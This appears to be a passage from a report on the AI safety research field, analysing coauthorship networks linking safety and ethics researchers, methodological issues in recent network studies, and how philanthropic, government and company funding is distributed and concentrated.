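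These disadvantages are greatest for someone whose next job depends on a long publication list. They may be smaller in AI safety, because many employers in the field are companies and non-profits that can hire for a particular skill. This could help explain why mechanistic interpretability and AI governance grew largely outside university departments, although neither field's history is a direct test of this idea.

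### What the four subfields have in common

All four subfields started with a practical problem and soon had places where newcomers could meet or train. The table treats the two interpretability groups separately.

| Community | Early work | Early workshop or training route | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning security | 2004, spam-filter studies | 2007, NIPS workshop | 3 years |
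| NLP interpretability | 2016, studies of grammar | 2018, BlackboxNLP | 2 years |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2020, online articles | 2021, MATS | 1 year |
| AI governance | 2016, Yale group | By 2019, GovAI fellowship | 3 years or less |
| Biological-risk evaluation | 2023, public studies | Early 2026, ERA fellowship | 3 years |

The dates are approximate, because private work on biological risk may have begun earlier and MATS was never only for interpretability. Even so, the early years of machine-learning security look fairly typical. The field went a long time without its own conference because existing security and machine-learning conferences already served it well.

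Funding also helped people in each subfield move between disciplines. A Google fellowship paid for Papernot's doctorate in machine-learning security, Anthropic paid salaries in interpretability, and the Frontier Model Forum's fund supported SecureBio's virology test. GovAI had received nearly $3 million from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a forum page about the organization's history.

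All four subfields survived, so comparing them can't show whether early meetings and money helped them survive. Some failed attempts to start a subfield may also have had a fellowship and a generous funder.

The subfields differ most in how easily people can retrain. Scientists from other fields can prepare for interpretability work at a computer, and Anthropic's hiring post suggests replicating published results to gain experience. Dafoe expected a newcomer to AI governance to need months of reading. But in the laboratory trial, 144 of the 153 beginners failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though half had AI help. Machine-learning engineers cannot quickly become laboratory virologists, although biologists can learn to test language models for biological-risk evaluation.

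## The few researchers who connect the communities

If people cannot quickly retrain, a subfield may depend on the few researchers who already work with both of its parent disciplines. A bridging author writes papers that connect two communities that would otherwise have few links, as Chloe and Dev do in the toy network. If AI safety relies on a few bridging authors, it could lose a lot when one of them changes jobs.

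*A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026), which maps coauthorship at one research institution, looks for bridging authors by finding people who combine high betweenness with publications in a wide mix of fields. It uses both criteria because someone can have high betweenness just by connecting two groups from the same discipline.

Two recent studies conclude that a few people account for many of the connections in AI safety, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Roytburg and Miller examined the divide between safety and ethics at large conferences, and social-science doctoral students at Columbia University mapped the researchers who wrote 200 well-known safety papers.

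### Why safety and ethics researchers keep apart

According to *Studying People to Study AI*, both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI systems to practical use. In 2018, ethics researchers gained two conferences of their own, AIES and FAccT.

Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that discourage collaboration. Critics of AI safety say that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. Critics of AI ethics say that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Yet the two fields share some problems. Both need ways to see inside a model, because ethics researchers want to explain an automated decision to the person it affects and safety researchers want to know what the model is doing.

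AI safety's reputation has probably kept people apart too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion, but adds that safety has since become a very popular topic in academia.

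Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for the divide in the text of the two fields' papers. They used a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledge the other field but keep to a separate agenda, 59 (1.7% of all papers scored) try to build something in common, and 32 mainly attack the other side.

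About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. Many of the remaining disengaged papers presumably mention it only in passing. The wording of titles and abstracts has become more similar, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

### How Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and people

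Roytburg and Miller posted their study in December 2025 and published it in July 2026. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to filter out papers that were about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The second filter was necessary because the keywords matched too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, they caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model did much better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with each other on 111 of them. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, which corrects for chance agreement. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be the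 uncorrected agreement rate, and the true kappa would be lower.

The keywords also determine which community a paper belongs to. A paper is "pure safety" if all its matching terms come from the safety list, "pure ethics" if they all come from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. Authors get their labels from their papers in the same way, so a single paper from the other community makes an author mixed.

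Only 9.5% of papers are mixed, but mixed authors are much more common. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, all of whom have at least two papers, 1,233 are pure safety, 1,003 are pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) are mixed. If each author had picked two papers at random from the corpus, 59% would be mixed, and the share would be higher for authors with more papers. The observed share is lower, so authors do specialise, but about half have still worked across the supposed divide between the two communities.

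Some of that crossing may only reflect the choice of keywords. The safety list includes the everyday words "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "hate speech" and "AI governance". A study of jailbreaks that uses hate speech as an example would count as mixed, and a paper on governing superhuman AI could count as ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's much lower figure of 1.7% suggests that many mixed papers use words from both lists without engaging with both fields, although the two corpora differ.

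### What the 83.1% means

Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1% in the author network, which they describe as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. They also report that 73.5% of links involving a safety researcher go to another safety researcher. The corresponding figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%.

We can infer something about the mixed authors from these three numbers. Suppose there are 100 links between safety researchers. If these are 73.5% of all links involving safety researchers, another 36 go elsewhere. Assume that all 36 go to ethics researchers. If they make up the 31.8% of ethics researchers' links that leave the group, there are about 77 links between ethics researchers. The network then has 100 + 36 + 77 = 213 links, of which 177, or 83.1%, stay within a community.

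The published figure therefore fits a network with only two groups. The same calculation reproduces, to within 0.1 percentage points, all ten overall homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller give for networks of authors and of papers. They must have either left the mixed authors out of their calculation or assigned each to one of the two groups.

If Roytburg and Miller left out authors who had published on both sides, their result describes only the remaining 49% and excludes the people most likely to connect the communities. It could also cover only a small part of the network. If people chose coauthors without regard to who had published on both sides, only about 24% of links would join two authors who had not. If Roytburg and Miller instead assigned mixed authors to the nearer side, the result covers everyone, but someone whose papers are 60% safety counts as a full member of the safety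 community. Their code and data are public, so another researcher could check which method they used.

In either case, homophily is well above chance. Based on the same three numbers, safety researchers hold about 55% of link ends and ethics researchers 45%, so random mixing would keep about 51% of links within a community (0.55² + 0.45²). The actual figure is 83%, and Roytburg and Miller found the difference statistically significant using their own null models.

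The divide is weaker when measured by the number of steps between people. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffle the labels. But the fuller figures make it harder to describe the two communities as closed.

| Maximum steps | Safety–safety pairs connected | Ethics–ethics pairs connected | Safety–ethics pairs connected |
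|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five co-authorship steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher than another ethics researcher. By seven steps, the difference between cross-community pairs and the average for pairs within a community is no longer statistically significant. Some of the distance between the communities arises because the ethics network is itself loosely connected. Researchers from the two communities seldom write together, but connections through chains of co-authors are fairly common.

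### How much depends on the best-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers pass through the top 1% of authors, about 46 people. 88.1% pass through the top 5%.

Roytburg and Miller state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of bridging connections, but the table behind this claim ranks authors. The difference matters to anyone acting on the finding, because supporting a few people is different from encouraging a certain kind of paper.

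The two null models show how much of this concentration is related to safety and ethics. One shuffles the labels, and the other rewires the links while keeping each person's number of links the same.

| Share of cross-community paths through | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, 50 authors removed | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
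| Top 1%, 100 authors removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1% of researchers still carry 52.9% of the paths, so only about 5 of the 58 percentage points are specific to the divide between safety and ethics, though the difference is statistically significant. Rewiring has a bigger effect, so the concentration depends partly on how research groups fit together and partly on some people having many coauthors.

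Other fields have the same pattern. Newman (2001), in *Scientific collaboration networks. II. Shortest paths, weighted networks, and centrality*, found that among physicists who posted preprints, on average 64% of a person's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single collaborator, and another 17% ran through the second most important one. In transport research, *Beyond coauthorship* finds that a few pairs of communities, such as traffic-flow research and work on automated vehicles, account for most of the bridging.

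Roytburg and Miller also removed the authors with the most links from the network, and they interpret the results as "extreme fragility". After 100 removals, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero. The same happened in both null models, probably because removing the 100 best-connected people removes all 46 people in the top 1%, leaving no paths through them.

The two sides can stay in contact even when a researcher's share of the paths drops to zero. If Chloe leaves the original five-paper toy network, no security researcher can reach a machine-learning researcher. If she leaves after Ana and Dev have written the sixth paper, everyone else who could reach the other side still can. Her share drops to zero in both cases, but only the first network was fragile. In the real network, the top 5% still carried 81.8% of the paths after 100 removals, which suggests that many routes shifted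 to the next most connected people.

A better test would remove authors and count how many safety–ethics pairs could still reach each other, and in how many steps. The analyst would repeat this in the null models and also remove the same number of authors at random. Roytburg and Miller's homophily figures come closer to such a test. When they removed the 400 authors with the most links, about 9% of the total, the share of links that run between the communities fell from 16.9% to 9.3%. Well-connected authors therefore supply more than their share of direct links between safety and ethics, which is good evidence that they matter but does not show that the two communities would separate without them.

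### A network built from 200 well-known papers

The Columbia students posted their first results in 2026 and asked AI safety researchers for criticism. They wanted to collect what people in the field regard as its core literature from 2015 to 2025. They started with landmark papers, followed online discussions, searched for the work of prominent researchers and checked four expert reading lists. The resulting 200 papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

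More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected component. In the databases Newman examined in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, the largest component held 57% of authors in computer science and 93% in biomedicine. The AI safety figure is high partly because the students chose papers by searching for prominent researchers, so the same names recur and connect the papers.

The students found that people who listed different employers on different papers make up less than 10% of authors but more than 60% of the top quarter by betweenness. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career, so they connect universities with companies, but not necessarily one discipline with another. A machine-learning professor who joins an AI company would count, even if all their coauthors were machine-learning researchers.

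The two percentages can't both describe the whole network. A quarter of 1,815 authors is about 454 people, and 60% of those is about 272, but 10% of 1,815 is only about 181. The figures would be compatible if the students had ranked only the authors whose betweenness was above zero.

A second problem is that people with several papers are more likely to appear among both the movers and the bridges, even if moving has no effect. An author with one paper always has a betweenness of zero, because all their coauthors are already linked through that paper. An author also usually needs at least two papers to show a change of employer. A fairer comparison would match each mover with someone who had written the same number of papers for one employer.

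The students also mapped links between institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most papers, but elite universities dominated the ranking by eigenvector centrality, which scores an institution highly if it collaborates with other high-scoring institutions. A paper written entirely by one company's staff adds to that company's output but doesn't link it to other institutions. The students conclude that the leading labs are "surprisingly insular".

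Universities, like AI companies, can rank higher for output or activity than for centrality. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026), which covers projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health, ranks Johns Hopkins University first for the volume of its collaborations but fifth for betweenness. The University of Washington, which came joint fourth for volume, was the strongest bridge. Unlike the companies, Johns Hopkins collaborated a great deal with other institutions, but most of its partners belonged to its own part of the network.

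### Objections and replies

One critic of the Columbia study thought 200 papers were far too few. MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and adding the lists kept by similar fellowships would bring the corpus to perhaps 400 or 500. The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis with a larger corpus. They had avoided keyword searches because they feared these would distort the results in a field with such varied participants, and that fear seems reasonable given Roytburg and Miller's lists.

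The same critic suggested that fellowships could explain why universities looked so central. A fellowship takes mentors from companies and universities, and its fellows may list the university where they study as their affiliation. The collaboration then appears to belong to the university, although the fellowship brought the people together. The students agreed that this was a possible error and said they would check how many of their authors with multiple affiliations were mentors or were otherwise connected to fellowships.

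Another critic pointed out that a hand-picked canon reflects the tastes of whoever picked it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has about 5,000 citing papers, which could supply a much broader sample. The students replied that any sample of this kind involves opinion, and that citations are harder to interpret than coauthorship.

Both sides have a point, because the right corpus depends on the question. A canon is suitable for finding out who connects the field's most influential authors, but not whether the whole field is connected, since it leaves out the less-known groups most likely to be isolated. The students also need a comparison field to show that AI safety is unusual. They have considered another area of computer science, and a commenter suggested research on making AI more capable.

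### How much a shared paper should count

The 200 papers have an average of at least nine authors each, so the treatment of long author lists can affect who appears central. An unweighted network gives every pair of coauthors a link of strength 1, however many others signed the paper. Newman proposed a weight that falls as the list gets longer:

w_ij = Σ 1/(n_k − 1)

The sum runs over every paper k that researchers i and j wrote together, and n_k is the number of authors on that paper. Newman reasons that a scientist has a fixed amount of time for each paper and divides it equally among the coauthors. Two people who have written three papers together, with four, two and three authors, get a link of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or about 1.83.

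Under this weighting, a paper with n authors gives each of them n − 1 links of strength 1/(n − 1), which add up to 1. The total strength of a person's links therefore equals the number of papers they have coauthored.

The Columbia students refer to "Newman's weighting" but use 1/√(n − 1) instead. With that formula, each author's links from one paper add up to √(n − 1), so authors gain more total strength from papers with longer author lists.

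| Authors on one paper | Total link strength per author, unweighted | With 1/√(n − 1) | With 1/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 101 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Under the students' formula, being one of 101 authors on a paper gives someone as much total link strength as writing ten two-author papers, whereas under Newman's it gives as much as writing one. The square root considerably reduces the influence of huge papers compared with no weighting, but doesn't remove it.

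Weights can also change the shortest paths. Newman treats the distance between two coauthors as 1 divided by the strength of their link, so that close collaborators are near each other. A link from a 101-author paper has a length of 100 under Newman's formula but only 10 under the square-root version. The square-root version therefore makes big papers much better shortcuts, which may raise their authors' betweenness. The students do not say whether they used the weights to calculate betweenness. If they didn't, the formula affects the strength of the links but not the ranking of people.

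Weighting changed who ranked as best connected in Newman's own results. In the unweighted network, the physicists with the shortest average distance to everyone else were all experimentalists, who work in large teams. They no longer dominated once the ties were weighted. In high-energy theory, the fifth best-connected of about 8,000 people had only three listed collaborators, but had worked closely with them, and they were well connected themselves.

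Roytburg and Miller weight the link between two people by the number of papers they have written together, regardless of how many other authors each paper had. Two people who appear together on two 50-author papers therefore have a stronger link than two who wrote one paper with no other coauthors. The Columbia students weight links between institutions by ln(1 + a·b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution. A ten-author paper split evenly between two institutions creates a link of 3.26, and one split nine to one creates a link of 2.30.

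No formula can recover how much time coauthors spent working together. Newman calls equal division a rough approximation, and some members of a large team work together more closely than others. The ranking is probably sound if the same people rank highly under several reasonable weights. Someone who ranks near the top only when long author lists count heavily may have signed many papers without connecting the communities.

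### Connections that joint papers do not record

Many ties in AI safety never lead to a joint paper. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes several overlapping groups as a single "epistemic community", meaning they have clear shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

A network made only from safety and ethics papers also leaves out links that people formed while working on something else. Newman describes two scientists who both studied social networks but whose shortest connecting path ran partly through papers on unrelated subjects. Newman considered this healthy because it meant that people had come to the topic from different scientific camps. Safety and ethics researchers may also know each other from earlier work on computer vision or language, so the distances Roytburg and Miller report are probably too long.

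These omissions make it hard to say how much AI safety depends on its bridging authors. Both studies support the claim that a small group accounts for a large share of the published connections, but neither shows that contact would collapse without that group. Roytburg and Miller's null models also indicate that most of the concentration would exist no matter how one divided the researchers.

Connecting the communities more closely could also have drawbacks. Roytburg and Miller want conferences to offer programmes that require technical and social scientists to write together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious about merging the communities, because separate groups can pursue different ideas without having to agree. They recommend starting with shared problems, such as unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and think joint work on these could eventually bring people together.

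An analyst could use job changes to measure directly how much collaboration depends on a bridging author. When the author moves from a university to a company, the analyst could check whether former coauthors keep writing with each other and with people in the other community. If they usually do, the author helped start those collaborations but is no longer essential to them, whereas the field has good reason to worry about losing the author if they usually stop.

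## Who pays for the research and what the money changes

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million. Governments and AI companies also pay for research but publish less about their spending, so the figures for philanthropy are the most complete.

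### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. These figures are for money promised, so a three-year grant can count in full in its first year.

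Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main philanthropic funders, using public information up to 1 November and some guesswork. Manifund, a platform for small grants, is itself one of the four funders in the last row.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
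| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. SFF distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mainly funds academic research. Its $10 million went to 27 projects.

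Some rows in the table include money for other causes. Macroscopic also funds animal welfare, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified SFF's grantees from their websites and assigned about 86% of the money to AI. The table also counts some money twice, because Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants.

The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been involved for years, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, which is large for a new funder but small compared with Coefficient's budget.

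Small grants have not followed the trend in total funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed individuals and new projects, made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024. Its database shows 20 for 2025, and the fund closed in August 2026. BlueDot has since filled much of the gap. By November it had made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them in 2026, averaging about $7,200. Coefficient's 232 grants in 2025 averaged $1.8 million. The small grants may matter more to a physicist or security engineer who wants three months to try out a safety topic.

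### Governments

Governments mostly pay through research agencies. In 2019 the US military agency DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a programme that funded defences against inputs designed to fool a model. DARPA chose Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology to lead one of the teams. It now runs a broader programme, AI Forge, with the US National Science Foundation. AI Forge covers interpretability, control and robustness, and its second round offered US universities about $1.5 million per award for one year's work.

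UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, which is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026. The fund combines government money with contributions from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, but Manifund found no published breakdown. Counting the whole fund as government spending would overstate the government's share, and also counting each backer's contribution separately would count that money twice.

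### AI companies and their staff

AI companies often give researchers products instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the company had recently released two. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This support can remove a real obstacle to research, but it doesn't cover salaries.

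The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety, biological defence and cyber defence. It had not published a list of recipients by 1 November, so the $250 million in the table is an estimate.

Much larger sums could come from Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring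 2027.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates that wealth from the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to giving for all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, about as much as all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

### Following a grant to a paper

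Analysts tracing who pays for interdisciplinary AI safety research usually start with a funder's database. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists each grant's title, recipient, amount and date. One entry is for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory at the University of Texas at Austin, but it doesn't include the researchers' names or the amount.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million in new commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its supporters. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies grant records, lists Coefficient's grant as $28.7 million over three years. If the total was close to $30 million, Coefficient supplied around 95% of it.

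Recipients' records also show how support changes over time. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to Epoch, which studies trends in AI. Coefficient's grants since June 2022 total $47.8 million, almost half of it from a single grant in October 2026.

The next step is to search the acknowledgements in papers for the funder's name. Lin, Sun and Shroff, for example, credit Schmidt Sciences in their comparison of safety and security. Acknowledgements show which authors a funder supported, but they seldom give amounts, and researchers may not mention a grant that supports their whole organisation.

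When a funder names the people it supports, an analyst can compare their papers from before and after the award. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports that Schmidt Sciences chose 28 fellows for its 2026 AI2050 programme. One of them, Florian Tramèr, was publishing attacks on machine-learning models long before the award, so another paper on the subject would not be evidence that the fellowship moved him into machine-learning security.

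A better comparison is between grantees and similar applicants who got nothing. Funders rarely publish their rejections, but one recent round shows how the comparison could work. grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects and the round funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. If these were otherwise similar to the funded projects, differences in what the two groups later published would be fair evidence of the money's effect.

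### What stays invisible

Public databases can miss very large grants. Manifund found three that Coefficient had announced but not listed: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $10 million for a new institute. The three total at least $240 million, about as much as all the 2026 grants then listed under Coefficient's main AI fund.

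Spending inside AI companies is a much bigger gap. No leading company appears to publish a full account of what it spends on safety research, and company staff don't need grants. If a company employed 100 safety researchers at $1 million each per year, including benefits and overheads, it would spend $100 million a year before paying for computing. That is more than any funder in the table except Coefficient gave in 2025.

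Even an analyst with access to a company's accounts would have trouble deciding what to count as safety spending. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer to use and easier to sell, so the company could reasonably record the cost as safety research or product development. The philanthropic figures therefore cannot show who pays for most AI safety work.

### How concentrated is the philanthropy?

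The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures how far a total is concentrated in a few hands:

H = Σ s_i²

Here s_i is funder i's share of the money. H is 1 with a single funder and 0.25 with four equal funders. If one of the four provides 70% and the others provide 10% each, H is 0.52.

H was 0.54 in 2025, based on Manifund's figures for individual funders. Coefficient's 72% share accounts for 0.52 of this (0.72² ≈ 0.52). On the expected figures for 2026, H falls to 0.33, the same as for three equal funders. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when H is above 0.18, although they designed that threshold for companies selling goods, not for charities.

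Much of the fall in H depends on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which has yet to arrive. Without it, H for 2026 would be 0.42. The 2025 figure omits Astralis. If Astralis gave $20 million that year, including it would make H 0.51.

Counting funders may also understate the role of individual donors. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of SFF's 2026 round and offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform shared by several donors. H for 2026 would be 0.35 by donor if he and Tuna also supplied all of Coefficient's money, but other backers provided over $200 million across all its causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

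Funding is less concentrated by number of grants than by money. Across the five funders with usable counts for 2025 (Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund), H is 0.79 by money and 0.32 by number of grants. There were several places to apply for $40,000 but very few for $10 million.

### Can money move researchers to a new topic?

The best causal evidence comes from biomedical research. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded to calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work on specified topics. Myers estimated how much extra money would persuade scientists to apply for topics less similar to their earlier work. Even a small change of direction required a substantial amount. However, the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than offset the extra cost.

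Redirecting people is expensive partly because applicants may not win the grant. If one applicant in five succeeds, a $1 million grant has an expected value of $200,000 for each applicant. Doubling the grant adds only $200,000 to that, which may not be enough to justify the work of learning a new subject and writing a credible proposal.

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied how NIH grants affect patenting by companies in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019). NIH committees score applications, and each disease institute funds its best-ranked ones until the money runs out. Two equally good applications can have different outcomes because one faced stronger competition. The researchers used these differences to separate the effect of funding from how promising the research was. They linked grants to the papers they supported, then to patents that cited those papers.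 An extra $10 million in funding led to two to three more company patents.

Azoulay and colleagues provide good evidence that money increases what a research area produces, but that growth can come entirely from newcomers, without established scientists changing topic. AI safety probably depends more on newcomers than biomedicine does, because it is young and growing fast. Myers's switching costs should also vary by subfield. A machine-learning researcher who moves from image classifiers to jailbreaks keeps most of the same tools, whereas a biologist with an equipped laboratory has more to give up. Applying Myers's estimates directly to either case would be a mistake.

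Funders' experience suggests that extra money does not produce good projects straight away. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, blamed its limited grantmaking partly on a shortage of grantmakers. But when the organisation looked for projects it was missing, he was surprised by how few excellent ones were ready for funding.

Grantmakers are still in short supply. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that there were perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide. If 60 people had to distribute the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, each would handle about $31 million. Luke Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient, says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions unspent for another year.

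### Does a dominant funder narrow the questions?

In a 2024 study of AI safety's epistemic culture, Ahmed and colleagues argue that the field's community-building and research reinforce each other. They traced many of the community's shared ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. They worry that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have become hard to separate, just as the community gains influence over policy.

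Concentrated funding could strengthen that loop. For example, 80,000 Hours recommends careers in AI safety, and says in its guide that it and most organisations on its job board rely largely on grants. Its main funder, Coefficient, also offers some of the jobs it recommends. 80,000 Hours discloses this in the guide, and the advice may be good, but a newcomer could receive advice, training and a first salary from organisations that all depend on the same donors.

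Funders also influence research directly through their calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) described 21 areas of technical safety research, marking its favourite topics with stars and those that would face a higher standard with daggers. The list is broad, but researchers who need money have a reason to choose a starred topic. The first group of topics in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* was adversarial machine learning. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer.

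Many grants don't start with an open application. Coefficient finds most of its AI safety grants through its own research, and Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals. This can help a funder find people who would not have applied, but it also favours people whom grantmakers already know or can easily find.

Funders mainly reply that the alternative was often no money. Hazell says organisations such as Coefficient have a strong record of starting groups and careers that would not otherwise have existed. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab with other job offers. Coefficient gave them seed money to start an organisation, and Brewer thinks they would probably have gone elsewhere if Coefficient had moved more slowly.

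This is plausible, especially for the early years, when the whole field's annual budget was $9 million. Concentration in a neglected field may mean only that other donors stayed away. But the evidence for the funders' record comes mostly from the funders and people they have paid. The same donors also funded much of the field's forgotten work, so it is unsurprising that they funded much of its best-known work. A fair assessment would include the grants that failed and estimate which successes would have happened without the funding.

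The terms of a grant may matter as much as who gives it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute gave long-term support to people instead of specific projects and tolerated early failure. Its researchers produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and explored more new topics. The funding was not assigned at random, so the difference may reflect the institute's skill at choosing people who were about to do original work. Still, the result suggests that a dominant funder could avoid narrowing a field by giving researchers more freedom.

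Another option is to let more people make the decisions. On Lightcone Commons, donors can see the evaluators' recommendations before they commit money. When two donors want the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to their total giving in that round. For a $400,000 project, a donor giving $6 million in the round would pay $300,000 and one giving $2 million would pay $100,000. Fifteen evaluators had confirmed by November, but the platform adds fewer new independent sources of money than evaluators, because Moskovitz and Tallinn are major donors both here and at SFF.

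### What if AI shares crash?

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index treats funders as separate, even if they would all lose money at the same time. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He wrote the questions for a strategy meeting in October. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude and said their own guess would be higher, if anything.

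A 10% chance of an 80% fall is an average loss of only 8%, but the fall itself could leave a research group unable to pay its staff. AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation would be directly exposed, and Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are too. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but the stake could still lose value in a crash.

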